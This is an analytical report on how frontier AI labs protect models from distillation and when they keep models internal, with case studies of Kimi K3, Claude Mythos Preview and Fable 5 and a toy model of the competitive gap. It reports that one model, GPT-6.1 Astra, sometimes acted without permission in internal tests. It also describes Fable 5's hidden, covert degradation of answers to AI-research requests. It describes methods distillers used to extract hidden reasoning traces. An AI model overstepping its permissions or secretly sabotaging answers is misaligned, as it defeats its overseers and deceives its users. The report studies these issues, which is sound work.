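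K3's test results don't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes two judgements of K3's quality, both made before Kratsios's accusation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, found K3 as good at agent-based coding as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026. If Ball's comparison is right, Moonshot could have reached that level with a teacher model from early 2026 and didn't need Fable.

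The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also wrote before the accusation but thought Moonshot had distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable. He added that distillation was far from the whole explanation, and that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in cyber skills and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. The weakness could equally mean Moonshot did less reinforcement learning in those subjects.

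Watermarks might be better evidence. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials were "finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models. A watermark is normally a hidden statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into its model's text. If Anthropic had put one only in Fable's answers and K3 reproduced it, that would strongly suggest K3 had trained on them. But Bessent did not identify the models or the patterns, and he may have meant something looser, such as a model giving the wrong name for itself. Even a real watermark wouldn't show how Moonshot got the text. Colville notes that people openly offer datasets of Fable 5's outputs on Hugging Face.

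Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign is about its Opus models, even though Anthropic could see the traffic and had an interest in supporting the White House. Anthropic says one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. The government may have unpublished intelligence. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, but the claim that it used Fable is unproven.

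### Hiding the reasoning and limiting its reuse

Like OpenAI with o1, Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning traces and shows customers a summary instead. The API also returns the trace in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to reuse these encrypted traces outside the original conversation and get Claude to write them out as text.

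Another developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even if Claude had resisted 99 per cent of the requests, about 120 would have worked. When the trace is hidden, a distiller can still ask for the working as part of the visible answer, as Anthropic says Alibaba did.

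Anthropic now limits how customers can reuse a trace. Its *Preserved thinking* explains that the API rejects a request if an encrypted trace comes back with different instructions, tools or earlier messages. The rule first applied to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw most of the abuse, and covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several recent models, only the account that produced a trace, or a linked account, can reuse it. Banning a distiller's account therefore makes it harder for the distiller to keep working on the encrypted traces it has already collected.

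Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker protection, from reading the traces of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

Honest developers have to adapt too. Many programs shorten the early part of a long conversation or change the model's tools halfway through, and either change now causes an error. A developer can tell the API to drop the affected traces instead, but then Claude can't see its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may make Claude write significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for.

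### Classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and flag suspicious ones. They covered distillation, frontier model development and dangerous subjects such as cyber attacks. The classifiers quietly sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side rather than from Chinese developers, and that this first method of enforcement lasted barely two days.

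The company now claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, meaning that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 1,000. The share of blocked requests that are honest also depends on how common distillation is:

honest share of blocked requests = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + cd]

Suppose a classifier blocks 95 per cent of requests from distillers and 0.1 per cent of honest requests. If one request in 100 comes from a distiller, about 9 per cent of the blocked requests are honest. If one in 1,000 does, about half of the blocked requests are honest.

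Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek. The charge makes it expensive to keep trying new techniques, but an honest customer may also have to pay for a request that got no answer.

### Account checks and shared warnings

Because a single request rarely looks suspicious, Anthropic also checks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, similar wording and coordinated timing. It can ask suspicious customers to prove their identity and bans those who don't. It sometimes bans the accounts involved within two hours of a campaign starting.

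Quick bans make a large distillation campaign more expensive but not impossible. At Alibaba's reported peak, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 36 an hour per account. At that rate, an account banned after two hours would yield about 71 exchanges, so a developer would need around 11,000 accounts to collect 800,000 examples. That is about half the number of accounts in the network Anthropic described in February. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

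One developer's defences can also send distillers to its competitors' models. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to use Fable to improve the cyber skills of GLM-5.3 but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees then turned to another American developer's top model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because they thought both models had weaker safeguards than Fable.

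This gives the leading developers a reason to warn one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make it harder for American developers to share this kind of information.

### The reported 90 to 99 per cent fall

On 12 October Anthropic said its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and compared the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against bioweapons.

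Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform. It can't count extraction it failed to detect, so some of the fall could be due to distillers hiding better. The measure also leaves out ordinary answers, computer code and grades, which a follower can still use for training. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic admits it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system.

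Lambert thinks Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. A 90 per cent fall would leave 15 to 40 billion, about the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A 99 per cent fall would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, still close to the amount DeepSeek used for R1's student models. The comparison is rough because Lambert's estimate covers more than reasoning tokens, but the remaining data could be enough for some useful fine-tuning, especially if the follower picks its questions well.

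The defences also cost Anthropic some revenue. It says it has turned away paid business amounting to trillions of tokens. At $20 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $20 million.

### Contracts, sanctions and bills

OpenAI's terms ban using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's ban it without permission. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, but that does little against someone with thousands of accounts under false names. Reuters describes distillation itself as legal. Several researchers who objected to the White House's accusation pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, and Xu says distillation doesn't legally count as intellectual-property theft in the United States. Using stolen credit cards and passwords is illegal, so prosecutors would probably find it easier to bring a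 case over the alleged method of access than over the training.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. If training on copyrighted lyrics is lawful, it is harder to argue that training on text with no copyright is theft, although Anthropic can still object to the broken contracts and false identities.

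The term "distillation attack" blurs the distinction between using stolen accounts and training on a model's answers. The word "attack" suits the first better. Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign" in Interconnects, since developers often use a model just to process and refine data they already have.

The American government has threatened penalties that go beyond contracts. On 23 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. American companies need a licence to supply a firm on the Entity List, so a listing could cut off the firm's supply of chips. In mid-November Reuters was still quoting this warning and reported no penalties for distillation.

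In its June letter, Anthropic asked Congress to help American developers share information about threats, to close loopholes in the chip controls and to penalise Chinese developers responsible for distillation. Xu wrote that the issue had quickly led to legislative proposals in Washington. He thinks that ending distillation completely would only temporarily set back the Chinese companies that rely on it, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

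### Whether the defences have slowed followers

Zhipu's failure to distil Fable is the best evidence that the defences work, but even that evidence comes from Anthropic and covers only cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was still only six to seven months behind in those skills. It might have done better if it had been trained on Fable's outputs, but nobody can tell from the finished model.

Measured lags don't show followers slowing down so far. At its release in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the public frontier than K3 had been. But this release is a poor test of the new defences, because Moonshot could have collected its data and done much of the training before the defences took full effect. The new limits also can't stop followers from training again on answers they have already collected.

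## Keeping models for internal use

The surest protection against distillation is to keep a model inside the company, because rivals then can't buy its answers and train on them. Few developers do this with their best models for long. Most restrictions let some people use the model for some purposes, and followers can learn something from each of these arrangements.

### Degrees of restriction

| Restriction | Example | What followers lose | What they can still use |
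|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | GPT-4, before March 2023 | Everything a release would show them, until launch day | Recruits and rumours during the wait, then the release |
| Gated release | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Outputs in bulk and most testing of their own | Published scores, and whatever partners let slip |
| Product without an API | OpenAI's Deep Research, at its launch | Control over each request, and a full view of the steps | Finished reports, and proof that the product works |
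| Refusal of certain work | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Outputs and help in the refused subjects | Everything else the model does |
| Internal-only use | Gemini for Google | All contact with the model | Recruits, rumours and theft |

None of these restrictions stops rivals from hiring a company's staff. If anything, someone who has worked on an unreleased model is more valuable to a rival, because nobody outside the company can study that model.

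A gated release makes distillation much harder because the developer knows each customer, so a follower can't hide behind thousands of fake accounts. A product without an API is a weaker barrier. Deep Research, for example, searches the web and writes a report. A follower can train on the reports, but it can't send the underlying model millions of requests of its own design. Buck and Anders expect companies to sell more products of this kind, partly because applications earn higher margins than API access.

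Keeping a model for internal use closes the most channels through which competitors can learn from it, but carelessness can still expose it. Gemini for Google is a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and keeps for its engineers, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The same commentary reports that a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Governments may also want to know about hidden models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

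### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic moved from internal use to a gated release and then to a general release with refusals in less than four months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports the leaked draft announcement | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives partners access | 42 |
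| 30 April | AISI publishes its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 65 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the programme | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because early signs during training had worried the company. It wanted to be sure that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. This was Anthropic's first such review, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. In later tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

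Anthropic gave these cyber skills as the main reason for not releasing the model generally. Its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. It also thought the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even with a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the first partners, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. Google could therefore use a competitor's best model, but the terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work.

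Anthropic planned to charge partners $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once they had used up their free credits. At that price, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 would cost about $540,000. A large developer could easily afford that, so Anthropic's choice of partners protected Mythos Preview from distillation much more than the price did.

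### Another model on the same test

Anthropic also gave outside testers access to Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-defended company.

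Twenty-three days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Willison's *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to the public.

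Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Two models that each had a 25 per cent chance of success would get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also became the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic may have kept some lead. The results also show that a developer can improve a restricted model without announcing a new one, which can make earlier test results out of date.

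The formula for hidden delays gives a rough idea of how close OpenAI was. Mythos Preview had been in internal use for 42 days when Anthropic announced it, and AISI published GPT-5.5's result 23 days later. Taking 30 April as the latest possible release date for GPT-5.5, the lag between the finished models was at most

23 + 42 − F = 65 − F days

where F is the number of days OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.5 before its release. If F was also 42, the lag was about three weeks. If it was 65, there was no lag. Even 65 days would have been very little time to train, test and launch a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have started before Anthropic's announcement.

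### What withholding Mythos Preview achieved

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI still reached a similar level. This is weak evidence that withholding never slows rivals, because OpenAI's model was already in training and Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores, so rivals knew what it could do. A better test would be a developer keeping quiet about a capability that rivals weren't already working towards. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 came closer to this, and no rival matched o1 before its release.

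Cyber skills may be especially hard to keep exclusive. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks these skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and working independently rather than from special training. If so, any developer that improves its general models will eventually reach a similar level, even without knowing how Anthropic did it.

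Anthropic had the more limited aim of giving defenders time. By early June, its roughly 50 initial partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That seems a real benefit, because the partners probably found many of these flaws before criminals could use a model of similar strength. However, a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it.

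Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair point against the strongest warnings. But OpenAI could also put safeguards on GPT-5.5, and a first few weeks without a catastrophe is little evidence of how useful an unprotected model would be to attackers. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

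Anthropic's June release, Fable 5, gave the public only part of the new model's ability. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. But classifiers send any cyber work they catch to Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5's cyber scores are close to that model's. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without those limits. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to other security professionals through a programme with three levels of access.

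Customers therefore got most of a Mythos-class model's general ability 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using one, but they still didn't get its cyber skills. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. Anthropic's system was designed to give worse answers to requests about frontier model development, such as software for the first stage of training or the design of AI chips. Anthropic notified users when the system sent a cyber or biology request to another model, but not when it made an answer worse.

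*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original description, which mentions three ways of weakening the answers. The company could change the request before the model read it, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or train a small set of extra weights to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about three requests in 10,000, nearly all from fewer than one in 1,000 organisations.

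A bad answer can do a follower more harm than a refusal. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another model, but one who gets a bad answer that looks plausible may spend weeks testing it. Honest researchers faced the same risk if the system flagged their work by mistake. A hidden restriction can also prevent outsiders from learning how good a model is at AI research, since their tests may trigger it.

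Critics found the covert limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities within hours. Nathan Lambert called them "appalling", and Dean Ball, then at a think tank, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports their reactions and Anthropic's apology the day after the launch.

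Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because it wanted to launch quickly, and visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them to find a way round. It also said hidden limits could be narrower, with fewer false alarms. It later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff", according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for any refusal.

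After the reversal, the restriction was visible, but customers still could not use Fable 5 for frontier model development, while Anthropic's own researchers could use the model behind it. The company said it was worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, replied that this arrangement would still advance the frontier while increasing the imbalance of power, since Anthropic was then the leading developer.

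Howard's objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, because the policy does nothing to slow Anthropic. It is weaker if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but the company has an obvious interest in thinking so. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, describes the decision as partly competitive and partly about safety, and calls both reasons legitimate. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, since both would have led to the same policy.

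### GPT-4 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer, releasing it in March 2023, about seven months after finishing the first stage of training. It says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, so the public knew little about the frontier when interest in AI was growing fastest.

The two delays aren't directly comparable because GPT-4's seven months include its post-training, while the 42 days for Mythos Preview start when Anthropic's staff began using an early version. But followers learned far more detail about Mythos Preview before they could buy a similar model from Anthropic.

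Developers also withhold models when tests reveal problems. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

This danger differs from the one Anthropic described in April. Anthropic was mainly worried about what other people would do with Mythos Preview, so it could reduce the danger by choosing who used it. A model that oversteps its permissions may be just as dangerous inside the company, where it could have access to valuable code and thousands of chips. Followers lose access to the model in either case, but a developer that shelves a model for overstepping its permissions might also have to limit its own use, and so give up much of the research advantage.

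### What AI researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether developers would release models that could speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits.

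Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on things like the company or government action. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

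The table gives the number of interviews in which each reason came up. One person could mention several, including reasons on both sides.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited compute | 10 | Pressure or intervention from governments | 7 |
| Security, and fear that the capability will spread | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
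| | | Outsiders' specialised uses are worth more | 4 |
| | | The knowledge will get out anyway | 3 |

These figures describe a small group, several of whom were recruited through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One researcher working alone sorted the reasons, and the team used Claude to classify each person's overall view. The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers find plausible than of what companies will do. The interviews also took place before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. They mostly concerned models for AI research, whereas Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the model was cyber attacks.

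### Reasons to keep a model internal

The most common reason interviewees gave for keeping a model internal was that selling it also helps competitors. A rival can distil the model, as the previous section describes, or use it to write training software and analyse experiments. A leader that keeps a strong research model to itself can use it for this work without giving rivals the same help.

Scarce compute makes internal use more attractive. A researcher who had left a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. If selling access brought in only $2 per $1 of compute, using that compute for research would produce five times as much value. But the company would eventually run out of good ideas, and once another dollar of compute produced less than $2 of research value, it would do better to sell access.

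A developer can sell models without selling its best one. One participant in the study expected companies to keep a large model internal and use it to train cheaper ones for customers. Rivals could then distil only the cheaper models, and the company would need fewer chips to serve each customer. Anthropic's pairing of Mythos and Fable has a partly similar purpose, but both use the same weights, so it doesn't save compute in the same way.

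Safety can be a real reason as well as a convenient one. Anthropic published its test results and gave Google access to Mythos Preview, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to disadvantage competitors. The restriction on AI research looks more self-interested because it applied directly to competitors' work. A company may believe its safety policy is right and still choose the version that harms its business least.

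### Reasons to release it

Developers need money, and selling access to good models is the most direct way to earn it. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories have to keep raising enormous sums, so they need to show investors growing revenue. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public just over a week before it released Fable 5. There is no public evidence that the filing influenced the decision to release the model, but a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to show that customers can buy its latest technology.

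The research savings from keeping a model internal don't immediately pay for chips. A smaller developer that depends on API revenue may therefore have to release a model even when internal use would be worth more in the long run. Google can use profits from its other businesses to keep a model internal for longer.

Customers also find uses that the developer wouldn't have thought of. A researcher at a frontier company argued that such companies know much less about other fields than about AI, so they gain more by trading with specialists than by trying to automate everything themselves. Customers also expose mistakes that internal testers miss. Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless requests, and planned to improve them after release. According to Buck and Anders, even OpenAI's staff were surprised by how people responded to ChatGPT.

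A public release probably helps with recruitment too. Researchers can show friends and future employers what they have built, and candidates can check whether a company is at the frontier. Field and colleagues mention a culture of boasting about new capabilities as one of the pressures that spread those capabilities. A company that asks its staff to keep quiet about their best work may have to pay them more or accept that some will leave.

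Governments can widen or restrict access to models. Some participants expected officials to demand access to powerful internal models, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that tried to keep one to itself. But the US export restriction on Fable 5 in June kept customers from using the model.

The pressure to release also depends on how close competitors are. When several developers have similar models, a company that withholds its own loses customers to the others without keeping the capability scarce. A leader whose models speed up its research might get far enough ahead to withhold a model without losing customers to competitors. Buck and Anders think such a leader could wait longer between releases, and outsiders would then know less about the frontier just as progress was speeding up.

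## Effects of internal-only use on competition and diffusion

If a leader stopped releasing its best models, followers could no longer test them or train on their outputs. They would fall further behind, but they could still make some progress by hiring the leader's staff, hearing rumours and doing their own research. How much further behind they fell would depend mainly on how much of their catching up comes from releases.

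### A small model of the gap

The model below is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured most of its inputs. Let G be the gap between the leader's best internal model and the follower's best model, in months of frontier progress. The leader advances by one month of progress each month, and the follower's own research would carry it forward by s. Hiring and leaks close a share p of the gap every month. Releases close a share r, but only of the part of the gap that the leader's public models cover. If its internal models run h months ahead of its public ones, then

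dG/dt = (1 − s) − pG − r × max(0, G − h)

where dG/dt is the monthly change in the gap. (This r and h have nothing to do with those in earlier formulas.) The last term is zero once the follower has caught up with the public models, because it then has nothing more to learn from them.

With s = 0.6, p = 0.04 and r = 0.06, if the leader releases everything immediately, the follower loses 0.4 months of ground each month and regains a tenth of the gap, so the gap settles at 4 months. If the leader releases nothing, the follower regains only 4 per cent of the gap each month, and the gap settles at 10 months. If the leader's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, the gap settles at 7.6 months.

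In that last case, the follower would trail the leader's public models by only 1.6 months, down from 4. Outsiders who saw only released models would think it was catching up, even though the true gap had almost doubled. Once the leader's internal models are ten months ahead of its public ones, the follower matches the public ones without learning anything from them, and holding models back for longer doesn't widen the gap.

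The lead also grows slowly. If a developer that is 4 months ahead stops releasing models, its lead in this model of catch-up grows to 6.3 months after one year and 7.7 months after two. Withholding a model for a few weeks, as Anthropic did before announcing Mythos Preview, would therefore add very little to a company's lead.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the gap, in months, at which the model settles.

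| Assumption changed | Leader releases everything | Internal models six months ahead | Leader releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Follower's own pace is 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Hiring and leaks close 8 per cent | 2.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Hiring and leaks close 2 per cent | 5 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Releases close 2 per cent | 6.7 | 8.7 | 10 |
| Leader's pace is 1.5 | 9 | 12.6 | 22.5 |

If the leader goes from releasing everything to releasing nothing, the gap is multiplied by (p + r) ÷ p, which is 2.5 with the starting values, regardless of how fast either company moves. The effect of withholding therefore depends on how much followers learn from releases compared with hiring and leaks. The gap in months also depends on the follower's own pace, which depends largely on compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the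 frontier, so a change in chip controls could matter more than any release policy.

A leader can also shrink the release channel while still selling its models, for example through defences against distillation like Anthropic's. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports the company's view that developers and cloud companies have to work on these defences together. The share r would fall by much less than the 90 to 99 per cent that Anthropic claims for harvested data, since followers also learn from a release in other ways. But if r fell from 0.06 to 0.02, the gap would settle at 6.7 months with every model on sale. The leader would get most of the effect of a six-month delay and keep its revenue.

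The model also assumes that hiring, leaks and releases each close a share of the gap, which is why the gap always settles at some level. If they instead delivered a fixed amount of progress, say 0.2 months each month, a follower that loses 0.4 months each month would keep falling further behind. A share seems more plausible at small gaps, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn. At large gaps, this assumption may overstate how much a follower catches up, since a company needs its own research to understand what it hears.

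### When the leader's models speed up its research

The last row of the table assumes that the leader's own models make its research 1.5 times as fast. The gap then settles at 9 months with full release and 22.5 months with no release. These are months of progress at the old pace. The leader now makes that progress 1.5 times as fast, so the calendar lags are 6 and 15 months.

A model could raise the pace of research to 1.5 without being able to do everything. Participant 7, a researcher at a frontier company interviewed by Field and colleagues, expected tools that would make their coding five times as fast. If programming takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and a model makes it five times as fast, the project takes 68 per cent as long, which is a pace of about 1.5. The pace would be lower if researchers spent the saved time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

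A fixed speed-up leaves out the feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. One way to include it is to let the leader's advantage grow with its lead. Suppose each month of lead makes the leader's research faster by a share a, so that its pace is 1 + aG. The gap then settles at

G = (1 − s) ÷ (p + r − a) if the leader releases everything

G = (1 − s) ÷ (p − a) if it releases nothing

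When a is 2 per cent, the gap is 5 months with full release and 20 months with no releases. When a is 5 per cent, the gap is 8 months with full release. With no releases, it keeps growing because the leader advances faster than hiring and leaks can help others catch up, so the second formula has no solution. In this version, withholding releases lowers the value of a above which the gap keeps growing from 10 per cent to 4 per cent.

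The value of a is unknown and may not stay constant. Ho wrote in April 2026 that the gains leaders get from their own models were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected this to change within a few years. Field and colleagues found doubts about explosive growth in 16 of their 25 interviews. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which many expected to be harder to automate. The runaway case requires the loop to stay strong as the lead grows, but if the leader's models only write code faster, a will probably fall as other parts of the work become the bottleneck.

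### Lost revenue, departing staff and parallel discovery

Withholding models could slow the leader down by reducing its sales. Ho says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so lower revenue would soon mean fewer chips. If a leader that released nothing slowed to 90% of its original pace, the gap in the basic model would settle at 7.5 months instead of 10. At 76%, it would settle at 4 months, the same as with full release, so a leader that loses about a quarter of its speed doesn't extend its lead by withholding. The leader would slow down less if it kept selling a weaker model.

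Employees may also leave to build what their employer won't release. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot at Google that the company declined to release to the public. They left in 2021, founded Character.AI and released their own chatbot in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. In the model, hiring and leaks would have to close 10 per cent of the gap each month, up from 4, to cancel the effect of withholding everything. One famous departure won't raise the rate that much, but a founder who leaves with several colleagues might, especially if their new company has plenty of chips. Character.AI never had enough compute to lead the frontier.

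Rivals may find the same methods anyway. If a follower's own pace matches the leader's, the gap shrinks to zero even if the leader withholds its models, though more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, fits this case. Withholding can therefore give a lasting advantage only over companies that are slower to begin with. The mathematical model also has only one leader. If Anthropic withheld its best model while OpenAI and Google released equally good ones, followers could learn from those, and h would stay near zero. A wide gap therefore requires all the leaders to withhold their best models.

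The remaining objection points the other way, because a follower also uses the leader's models as research tools, and losing them would lower its own pace. If s fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap without releases would settle at 12.5 months. A single leader can't slow a follower this much while other developers sell good coding models and open-weight models can still be downloaded.

Kevin Xu expects Chinese developers to recover from any loss of distillation, even if releases are gated or delayed. In Interconnected, he suggests that allowing some distillation may help keep a competitor behind, because a student model can't become more capable than its teacher. That reason is weak, since students have sometimes overtaken their teachers, but access to a rival's outputs does reduce the need to build anything better. If losing access eventually raised a follower's own pace to 0.7, the gap without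 releases would settle at 7.5 months, a quarter less than in the basic case.

### Concentration of power

A developer that keeps pulling ahead could end up with abilities that no competitor, customer or government can match. Power concentration came up in six of Field and colleagues' interviews. One former researcher at a frontier company feared that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the technology's future.

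The main argument against one company coming to dominate is that several are close together at the frontier, and all the others would have to miss the breakthrough. This was a good argument in early 2026, when the lead changed hands every few weeks or months, but it would be a poor one in the runaway case, where a one-month lead would grow each month. Public releases also do less to spread power than they seem to, because a company that sells a model through an API can raise the price, change the model or close a customer's account. Only open weights give users a model that the developer can't take back.

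Withholding models also makes theft more rewarding. AI Frontiers argues that a country trying to reach the frontier would have to steal a model while it was still internal, because waiting for the release would leave it months behind. In the basic model, stealing the leader's newest weights saves a follower 4 months if the leader releases everything and 10 months if it releases nothing. The benefit fades, and a year after the theft the gap without releases is back to 3.8 months. The benefit would last longer if the stolen model could do AI research and the thief had the chips to run many copies.

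AI Frontiers adds that no single company has enough reason to pay for the strongest protection. The tightest measures slow research and put off staff used to an open culture. So a leader that withholds its models to stay ahead may be protecting something much more valuable with about the same security.

### Slower spread of benefits

Internal-only use would make customers wait for better medical software, translation or programming help. If the leader released nothing, the best model anyone could buy would be the follower's, which is 10 months behind the frontier in the basic model. If every leader instead kept its internal models six months ahead of its public ones, customers would be six months behind. Hospitals and schools also need time to learn how to use a model, and they can't start until they have one.

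A developer that keeps a model internal can still use it and sell the results, for example by designing a drug or repairing widely used software. This works best where one organisation can do the whole job, and works badly for thousands of small uses that depend on local knowledge.

Followers would also have less reason to cut prices. While the leader sells a strong model, followers have to match it or undercut its price. If the leader stops selling, customers have fewer alternatives, and followers can charge more for weaker products. Competition among followers would limit this, since many of them publish their weights, which anyone with enough chips can run.

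### Slower spread of dangerous capabilities

Restricting access to a model delays attackers as well as customers. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the best test of this so far because it came out after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

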